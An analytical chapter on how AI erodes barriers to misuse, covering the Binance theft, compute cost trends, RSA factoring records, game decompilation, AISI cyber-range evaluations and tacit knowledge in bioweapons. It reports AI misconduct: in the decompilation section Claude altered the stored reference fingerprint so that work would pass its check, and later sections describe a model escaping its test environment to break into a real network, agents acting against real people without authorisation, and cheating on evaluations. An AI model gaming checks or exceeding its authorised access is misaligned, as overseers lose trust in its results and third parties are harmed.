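The volunteers were often wrong about what was secret. The agent worked out one home address from the name of a family's email domain, though the man who lived there had thought the address was nowhere on the internet. It uncovered an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships. In both cases, the available data had left little uncertainty all along, but nobody had found it worth the effort to combine it. People who say that only their family knows something may be making the same mistake.

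Models can also help remove such traces before publication. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports that a large enough group of AI detectors can now remove identifying details from clinical notes very safely. A hospital can do that with records it controls, but the daughter cannot edit what her friends have posted or what a model has already learned.

### The Binance theft

Some facts about a target can't be predicted from patterns or found in public sources. Passwords and access tokens are random by design, the details of a company's internal systems seldom appear online in full, and families have memories that nobody wrote down. An attacker has to get these from the target or from someone the target trusts.

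The theft of US$6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how much work this can take. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars) sets out the sequence from Binance's own account:

- In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed afterwards, replaced the computer and changed the credentials.
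- In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, had interviews with a company that did not exist, including a video meeting with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
- On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft. The first withdrawals, of more than 233 million units of the currency XRP, took four minutes.

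The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The attackers spent more than four months preparing for a theft that lasted less than four hours. Sham job interviews were a well-known trick by then, and nobody guessed a key at any stage of the attack.

Binance's response in June protected the credentials, but the hackers had already learned what the employee did and who else worked on the wallets, and a company cannot change those facts the way it changes a password. After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*). The owner of a stolen secret can replace it, unlike a voice, but replacing it helps only if they discover the theft in time.

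### When guessing gives way to stealing

The Binance case supports an objection to the entropy argument. An attacker who can steal a secret doesn't need to guess it, and theft has nearly always been the easier way to get a random key. High conditional entropy therefore shows only that pooled data and larger models won't remove the barrier by prediction, not that the barrier will last. The attacker still needs access, which depends on breaking into computers, fooling people or paying insiders.

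AI can make it easier to gain access to a secret without predicting any of it, which changes the forecast of which barriers will persist. Models are becoming better at intrusion, and a cheap dossier can show which employee to approach and what kind of job might tempt them. Companies make access easier still when they give their own AI tools broad permissions, as the Binance hackers' use of an internal tool suggests.

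The distinction still matters because one voice model can clone millions of people's voices for almost nothing, while stolen credentials usually open only one organisation's systems, and the next victim requires another theft. An attacker can also retry a voice clone privately and for free, whereas trying to get access can alert the target. Binance said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before this one got through.

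Cheap agents will erode some of that difference. The attackers may have spent part of the time before the Binance theft waiting for an opening, such as an engineer who wanted a new job. A better model cannot create such an opening at a particular company, but it can approach many more companies at once, which helps a thief who is willing to rob any of them. An attacker who needs one specific secret has fewer openings to choose from, so the barrier should last longer against them.

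In the telephone fraud, the caller may not need to steal a secret such as the name of the daughter's boyfriend, because a frightened parent may say it first.

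## Computing power: how quickly this barrier falls, and for whom

A fraudster needs a machine to process the data about the daughter. For voice cloning, that machine can now be a phone, although developers trained the models on far larger computers. How much computing power an attacker needs depends on whether they are training a model, adapting an existing one, or running one.

A rule of thumb for language models shows how much the computation needed for training and for running a model differs. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters. The last column assumes a single graphics card that performs 30 trillion useful operations a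 second.

| Use | Tokens | Operations | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 years |
| Fine-tune it | 10 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 17 hours |
| Generate one reply | 1,000 | 6 × 10¹³ | 2 seconds |
| Generate a million replies | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 23 days |

These times ignore memory limits, which slow down single replies and make it hard to fine-tune a model this big on one card. Someone who downloads the weights still avoids the 1,900 years of training. Most attackers therefore need only enough computing power to fine-tune or run a model, and training matters to them mainly because it determines when somebody will release a model worth downloading.

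Some dangerous capabilities don't require a large training run. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Tools like this could help design biological weapons, so the size of a training run is an imperfect guide to how dangerous the model is.

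### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues cite this fall in price and attribute it to better chips and better algorithms. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Together, these trends cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year, close to the 3.8 implied by the ImageNet prices.

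Pilz and colleagues argue that small groups usually don't catch up with large ones, because the gains that help small groups also make the largest budgets go further. In their illustration, the biggest investor is the first to reach a dangerous capability, X, followed by a smaller company and then by individuals. By the time the smaller company can afford X, the biggest investor has already reached Y, which is more dangerous.

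In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a few companies developing a dangerous capability and its spread to others the "critical period". During this period, governments can learn about the capability from those companies and prepare defences. This only works if the companies notice what their models can do, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after release.

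For simplicity, the argument assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new efficiency gains, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. But the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and keep some improvements secret, so their lead may be bigger than the argument implies. The last assumption matters most for misuse, and it overstates the delay before others gain access to a capability, since people can use open-weight models without waiting until they can train their own.

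### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs C / fᵗ, so someone with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln f

years. The difficult part is choosing f, since measured rates differ a great deal.

| What became cheaper | Period | Total change | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 2006–2021 | Doubled every two years | 1.4 |
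| Computing power to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 2012–2019 | Down 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Training an ImageNet classifier | 2017–2021 | $1,000 to $5 | 3.8 |
| Training a model as good as GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | Down to a tenth | 3.2 |
| Buying output at the level of GPT-4 | 2023–2025 | Down to a fifteenth | About 4 |
| Model size needed for a fixed test score | One year, reported in January 2026 | Down to a tenth | 10 |

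The last two figures come from *Small models, big threats*, a RAND study (Puri, 2026), and apply to running a model rather than training it. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the memory and a tenth of the operations for each token. Training it takes a tenth of the computation only if it learns from the same amount of data, and developers often give small models more. A factor of about 4 is therefore a safer guess than 10 for the reduction in training computation.

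If a capability costs $100 million to train today, the waiting times are as follows.

| Budget | f = 1.4 (better chips only) | f = 4 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6.8 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | 14 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| $10,000 | 27 years | 6.6 years | 4 years |

Each tenfold reduction in an attacker's budget adds the same delay, about 20 months if costs fall fourfold a year. A small budget is therefore a weaker obstacle than it looks, provided that costs keep falling. The wait depends much more on how fast costs fall than on the budget. An attacker with $10,000 might have to wait only until the early 2030s, but a forecast that mistakenly used the rate for chips alone would put the date in the 2050s.

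For an attacker who downloads weights, C is the machine needed to run the model. If the capability needs a model with 300 billion parameters and a good laptop can run one with 30 billion, the attacker waits one year at Puri's rate for model size, or 20 months if the required size shrinks by a factor of 4 each year.

### From a leading model to a laptop

Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. The tenfold fall is in the model size needed to score 35%. That is a middling score, since the highest was 52%, so the fall is only weak evidence of how quickly the size needed for the best performance shrinks.

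In Meta's Llama family, small models also gained more than large ones, until models of every size scored roughly 45%. Part of this convergence may be illusory. Puri warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on such tests without making them equally useful, and small models have more to gain from that. Small models also have less room to store facts, so the model size needed for a task will probably shrink more slowly if the task relies on wide knowledge than if it relies on a narrow skill.

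Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, also reduces the memory a model needs. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but only 15 at four bits, which fits on a good laptop. The smaller version usually loses some quality.

Estimates of the diffusion lag are rough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of less than a year for the best open-weight models, many of which are too big for a home computer. Puri's evidence allows an estimate for smaller machines. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, in June 2024. By January 2026, several open models with about 32 billion parameters or fewer had overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The lag on that measure was therefore at most 19 months. It could easily be longer for work that takes an agent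 many hours, which a vote on a single answer doesn't test.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the lag. The stronger model can supply thousands of worked answers to exactly the problems the weaker one needs to learn, whereas ordinary text also teaches it people's mistakes and digressions. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments and training behind those answers. A thousand answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $40 at the price of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's cheaper successor to GPT-4.

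This saves only part of the cost of training, because such a small set of answers is enough only for a model that has already been pre-trained. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. Its owner can limit unusually high volumes of requests but cannot recall answers that someone has already saved.

### Attacks that fit on a single chip

Puri estimated how much computing power misuse takes by dividing past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the text, images and audio each would require. He measured the computing power needed to generate each item on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, then varied details such as model size and audio length. Most of the estimates were within the capacity of one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would be enough for even the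 highest estimates.

The simulation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven. Some support comes from an experiment he cites, in which open models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But generating the material is only one step, and the simulation does not show that a campaign would reach anyone or earn money.

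Governments would find it hard to restore this barrier by restricting chips. Puri also measured five legitimate uses, including transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and every one needed more computing power than any of the simulated attacks. A limit low enough to stop the attacks would therefore stop all five uses too. Rules aimed at large training runs would not solve the problem either. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, over five times the number used in the invented example above.

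### The RSA records: when skill gets cheap and chips do not

Computing power limits some attacks, most clearly codebreaking. An RSA public key, widely used in encryption, contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Researchers test how hard it is to find the primes by factoring published challenge numbers, and in September 2026 they broke the factoring record twice in 16 days.

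| Challenge number | Size | Date | Computing power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | About 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | About 13 GPU-years | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years | Ten days |

A GPU is a graphics chip that can also run AI models, and a GPU-year is the work one such chip does in a year. The computation described in *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) used tens of thousands of machines around the world.

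Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260. Scientific American initially reported that he had seemingly done it without AI, but he later credited the company's Devin agents in a technical account. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of that account, the agents helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the computation. The mathematical method and the open-source program, CADO-NFS, already existed. Lu estimated that sieving, the longest stage, was about ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known effort, and that the whole computation cost about $414,000.

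Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored RSA-896 with Claude, which adapted the same program for GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took about 30 GPU-years. At Lu's prices, that would have cost a little over $900,000, but Weis had access to idle machines. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) describes low-priority jobs that ran on as many as 2,048 GPUs between Anthropic's regular work.

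The agents did much of the specialist programming, but few individuals could have paid for the GPUs. Both men worked at AI companies and knew what to ask for, so neither record shows that a novice could have done the same, and even a novice with perfect software would have needed the GPUs.

How the barrier rises with the size of the key is well understood. For a number n, the work grows roughly as

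exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The formula predicts that factoring RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, and in practice it took about 2.2 times as much. A 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. That is roughly $28 million at Lu's prices, or five months on 2,048 GPUs, so organisations with large data centres could factor these older keys. The cost may already be lower. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor such keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them.

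A 2048-bit key, the usual size today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the same formula. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, gives the same figure. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two years and nothing else changed, it would take 70 years for a 2048-bit key to become as cheap to factor as RSA-896 is now. A much better algorithm or a large quantum computer could end that wait early, but cheaper chips and better programming are not enough.

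### What money still buys

Misuse at large scale remains expensive even when a single use is cheap. Paleka and colleagues' agent compiled dossiers on people for $16 each. At that price, profiling a million people would cost $16 million. If the price fell fourfold a year, someone with $100,000 would have to wait 3.7 years to afford that many. A criminal who needs only a hundred dossiers could compile them today for $1,600.

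Long agent runs need a lot of computing power for a different reason. An agent has to take account of what it has already done, and that record keeps growing. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps writes a million tokens, but it processes about 500 million if it rereads the whole record at every step. Storing intermediate results avoids most of this repetition but takes more memory. Small machines will therefore probably be able to run the AI for a convincing message well before they can run it for a long intrusion into a company's network, which also requires more of the skill discussed in the next section.

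The largest developers also keep their lead in capability, though it matters less in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which better models bring little practical benefit. Voice cloning seems close to one, since a small model on a phone now scores about as well on voice similarity as a commercial service. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, everyone else can catch up. A slight advantage can still decide direct contests, such as those between an attacker's model and a defender's.

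Providers' control over hosted models limits misuse only while attackers have no good alternative. Puri notes that OpenAI has shut down accounts used for cyberattacks, and he expects such measures to make offline models more attractive to attackers. The control is therefore most effective for capabilities that open-weight models do not yet have, and each new open-weight release leaves fewer of these.

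### Whether old capabilities still matter

One objection is that a capability may be of little use by the time it reaches people with modest means, because defenders have had time to prepare. The leaders can use their newer models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and they can run many more copies. If so, the spread of last year's capabilities should be less alarming than the formula implies.

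RSA supports the objection up to a point. Most users moved to 2048-bit keys long before anyone publicly factored an 896-bit number, so the new records mainly threaten equipment that nobody has updated. But changing a key does not protect files that an attacker has already copied. As Eisele points out, anyone who saves an encrypted file today and obtains the private key years later can read it. The key used to encrypt a design that must stay secret for ten years therefore has to resist attack for that long.

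The objection is weaker where the defence depends on people or biology. Developers can update software overnight, but 12 minutes of training barely improved listeners' ability to recognise AI voices. Sexual deepfakes harm the people they depict even when viewers know they are fake, so better detection removes only some of the damage. Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

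## Skill exercised on a computer

An attacker who has the chips may still lack the skill to use them, and much skill is hard to teach in writing. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. This long held back automation, because programmers had to write down the rules before a computer could follow them.

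Models that learn from examples avoid this problem. Face-recognition networks learned from photographs, without anyone having to specify how people tell faces apart. How much of an attacker's skill a model can learn this way depends on why the skill is tacit.

### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, with research on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides it into three kinds. Relational knowledge could be written down, but someone may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise that a newcomer needs it. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in its life. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues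 that it cannot judge how much a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge but, as far as anyone can foresee, not collective knowledge. Most skills mix all three, and a learner can't easily tell them apart because each seems to require time with an expert. A skill can therefore look like a more durable barrier than it is. For example, much of what the laser builders had to learn in person was relational, so somebody could have written it down.

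Models acquire relational knowledge most easily. An expert who leaves a step out of a manual may have explained it to a beginner on a forum, and a model can learn from both. A model that can run programs may also find the missing step by trial and error. Neither method reliably reveals an organisation's secrets, such as credentials and internal procedures. Somatic knowledge hardly matters for work at a keyboard, though it matters a good deal in a laboratory.

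Collective knowledge is the disputed case. Even if nobody can explain it, a model may be able to learn it from examples if the community has left enough of them. Programmers share a sense of what natural, readable code looks like, and models now write such code. Collins holds that machines lack knowledge even when they can do things, because they don't share human social life. But a victim is harmed by what the machine does, whether or not it has knowledge. A small community, such as one company's staff, leaves few public examples of what its members consider normal, so a model has much less to learn from.

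### Why software gave way early

Programmers leave unusually good records of their work, and far more of them than skilled negotiators do. They publish code along with the history of its changes, discuss their errors in public, and often describe security flaws in detail after fixing them. A model can learn from the mistakes and corrections as well as from the finished code.

A computer can also check much of the work. For example, it can run tests on a program, so no expert has to grade it. Developers use such checks in training, where a model attempts many problems and an algorithm reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The model can then become better than the examples it first learned from.

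Failed attempts are cheap, too. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

When a model attempts a task a hundred times, an automatic check can pick out the attempt that worked. The gain is usually smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In the telephone fraud, by contrast, a parent who becomes suspicious hangs up, and the fraudster is unlikely to get another ninety-nine tries.

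The model can also do the whole task itself by writing commands, reading the results and writing more commands. It doesn't need hands or a person to carry out its suggestions. Looking for flaws in a copy of a program has all these advantages, but talking a bank into releasing a payment has few of them, because banks don't publish their fraud checks and a fraudster may lose the account after a failed attempt.

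### Rebuilding a video game

Rebuilding old video games is an unusually clear example of skill exercised on a computer. A game company writes source code, which people can read, but sells only the console instructions that a program called a compiler produces from it. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code that compiles to exactly the same instructions, so they can check every piece against the original.

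Reverse engineering a video game of moderate size used to take several people years. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the task trivial. The site's administrator still saw value in human guidance and code review, but wrote that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a version that works at a basic level.

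Chris Lewis began decompiling the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* in September 2024. He eventually let Claude work through the game's functions, the small units of a program, for eight hours or more without supervision. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis reports that this achieved more in three weeks than the previous three months had. The share of matching code rose from about 25% to 58%, and further changes to his methods brought it to about 75%.

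Then progress stalled, "perhaps for good", Lewis wrote in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions of more than 1,000 instructions. Lewis and Claude had also both failed for months on a function of only 86 instructions, which calculates an inverse square root. When Lewis wrote, 124 functions remained.

Later in 2026, newer models and other hobbyists finished them all. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis credits the community more than any model, though he says coding agents greatly accelerated the work. He reports that decompiling the first game in the series then took 84 days, compared with nearly two years for the second. Experience and better tools probably account for part of the difference. Even so, the January plateau, like the flat periods in McNerney's simulations, did not predict what came next.

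The project also depended heavily on its automatic check. Claude needed at most 28 attempts for 85% of the functions it matched, but one took 87, which would have been unbearable to check by hand. Once, when Claude could not match a function, it changed the stored fingerprint of the original game that the software used for comparison. Lewis had to discard all the work that followed, and he then blocked changes to the fingerprint. He also abandoned a tool that made random edits to increase the percentage of matching code, because a higher percentage often did not bring the code closer to the original.

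He used GLM, a much cheaper open-weight model, for routine jobs and saved the stronger models for difficult functions. Some of the skill was therefore already available to people who couldn't afford the leading models.

### Finding flaws: from minutes to hours

Working out what a program does without its source code is also useful to people looking for security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models for this skill, among other abilities. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text.

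The 2025 results already appear outdated. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in March of that year, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also measures the length of task that a model can handle, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task that models could handle was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it derived for general software tasks from the results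 of METR, a research non-profit.

With a doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview arrived a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six AISI tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at these tasks, so the comparison may exaggerate the jump somewhat.

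The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests could no longer show where the newest models would start to fail. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

Anthropic's own tests show further gains since then. The company reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 performs at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and beats Claude Opus 5 by a wide margin on almost all the published ones, including one based on the Firefox browser.

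### Completing a whole intrusion

Finding a flaw is only one step in an intrusion. An attacker who gets into one computer usually has to reach others, obtain wider permissions and find whatever they came for. AISI tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In a range called The Last Ones, the model has to complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment.

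| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
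| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

Small gains in reliability can make a large difference over a long chain of steps. If the 32 steps were equally difficult, a model that succeeded at each one 96.3% of the time would complete the whole chain in three attempts out of ten. Raising that rate to 98.4% would double its successes to six in ten, though tests of the individual steps would show hardly any change. The real steps differ in difficulty. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22, while Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up in April, averaged 16 and never finished the chain.

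Attackers can also get some of this skill by paying for more computing power. Mythos Preview kept improving up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older models do.

### The case against the simulations

AISI itself supplies much of the sceptics' argument. In the spring tests, the model started with access to a network that had deliberate weaknesses, no defenders and none of the usual defensive software. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

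Defenders matter because a failed attempt can alert them, and they can then shut the intruder out. Suppose, as before, that each attempt at a step has a 2% chance of success, but also a 5% chance of alerting someone who shuts the intruder out. The intruder then succeeds only about 29% of the time, however many attempts they had planned. Staff also know what normal activity looks like in their organisation, which is collective knowledge that an outsider can't get from public records.

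The protection is weaker for potential victims as a group. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who would accept any one of ten such companies as a target has a 97% chance of getting past that step in at least one.

A test score may also overstate how well a model would do elsewhere if the model reached the goal through a fault in the test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of simulated networks in June, found that the leading systems completed a meaningful share of realistic tasks but could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish.

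AISI answered part of this criticism in December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route to a successful attack. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted such a route, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. The two models solved Zero Energy without human help, using routes its designers had not intended.

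This is strong evidence that the June assessment of reliability is out of date, at least for networks like this one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. But secure settings are only part of a defence, and getting past them is different from getting past staff who are looking for intruders and can change the network during the attack.

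In a more realistic test, the American consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap piece of supporting software then closed the gap between the models. This matters more for forecasting than the original ranking, because a model's score on its own can understate what it does with better tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) draws the same conclusion, though it also calls for faster American investment in AI attack and defence, which the company sells.

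Defenders have also tried models on working systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a search for faulty settings on the institute's own research platform. The British government has tested models in its own cyber defence, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the science department (DSIT) and the NCSC, warns that evaluations in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world. Trials on working systems show whether a model can cope with their complexity. They are less informative about stealth, because the owner has authorised the model's access.

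### What attackers have done so far

Real intrusions are the best evidence about defended organisations, although outsiders hear mainly about the detected ones. In late 2025, Anthropic reported what Booz Allen calls the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. According to Booz Allen, AI can now carry out much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

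In two other cases in 2026, nobody ordered the attack. Booz Allen describes a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. These were malfunctions, not misuse, but they show that models can use such skills outside a simulation.

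People still did important work in the Binance theft, which depended on winning an engineer's trust through sham job interviews. Gaining trust has few of the features that made software easy for AI. It leaves fewer records, nobody can check it automatically, and a failed attempt may expose the whole operation.

The groups behind the espionage campaigns probably had skilled hackers already. AI mostly lets them do more work, so these cases are weak evidence that a novice could do the same. The game projects are more suggestive of what novices can do, because people with only a subscription produced working versions, though often poor ones.

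A novice would also have to get past the safeguards on public models, which were switched off for the Zero Energy test, or avoid them by using an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it in the first half of 2027, but it could take longer. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3, which AISI assessed with its American counterpart in July, still trailed the leading closed models from the United States.

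## Skill exercised by hand in a laboratory

A model can test software itself, but a person has to carry out its advice on biology and may wait days to find out whether it was any good. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

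Slow tests take away most of the benefit of repeated attempts. If each attempt took a week at the bench, eight weeks would allow only eight. With a 2% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 15%, compared with 87% for a hundred attempts. People get better with practice, though, so later attempts are more likely to work. The dispute is over how much of that practice AI advice can replace.

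### Weapons programmes and their teams

The argument that hands-on practice matters comes largely from history. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit skill, so the ability could fade if people stopped using it. They wrote in The Independent that physicists in the Manhattan Project expected producing the uranium and plutonium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the design work would not be difficult enough. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

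Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about biological weapons. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and handling. She considers the lack of people with specialised knowledge the greatest barrier to making such weapons. In her account, bioweapons programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors wanted, however much they spent. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of these programmes, also emphasises the teams and institutions in which scientists learn to make a technique work.

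State programmes are an imperfect guide to what a small group would need, because states usually wanted large numbers of reliable weapons. They also lacked many things besides skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of the other requirements for a nuclear weapon, including processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. This makes it hard to tell how much of a programme's size and slowness came from the need for hands-on skill.

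Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the argument about AI is over whether such knowledge can be formulated explicitly.

### The reply that much of it can be written down

Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey go further in their 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments give a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge to stop an attacker.

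One paper concludes that language models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. It examines past cases, including a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb and earlier efforts to document laboratory work with viruses. From these it lists what makes a technical project succeed, limited to things that a language model can put into words. It also reports the answers of three 2024 models to questions about a difficult laboratory procedure, and judges their guidance accurate.

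The examples support a weaker conclusion than that. One extremist's success shows that someone can learn difficult chemistry for the purpose, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and chemicals are generally more predictable than living cells. Nobody followed the models' instructions in a laboratory. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work relies on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from hands-on mentors and current AI training does not capture. If she is right, a novice could have perfect instructions and still fail.

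Brent and McKelvey have a stronger case when they say that the barrier needs measuring. Historians can show that past programmes relied on experienced people, but those programmes had no AI to consult.

### Troubleshooting on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

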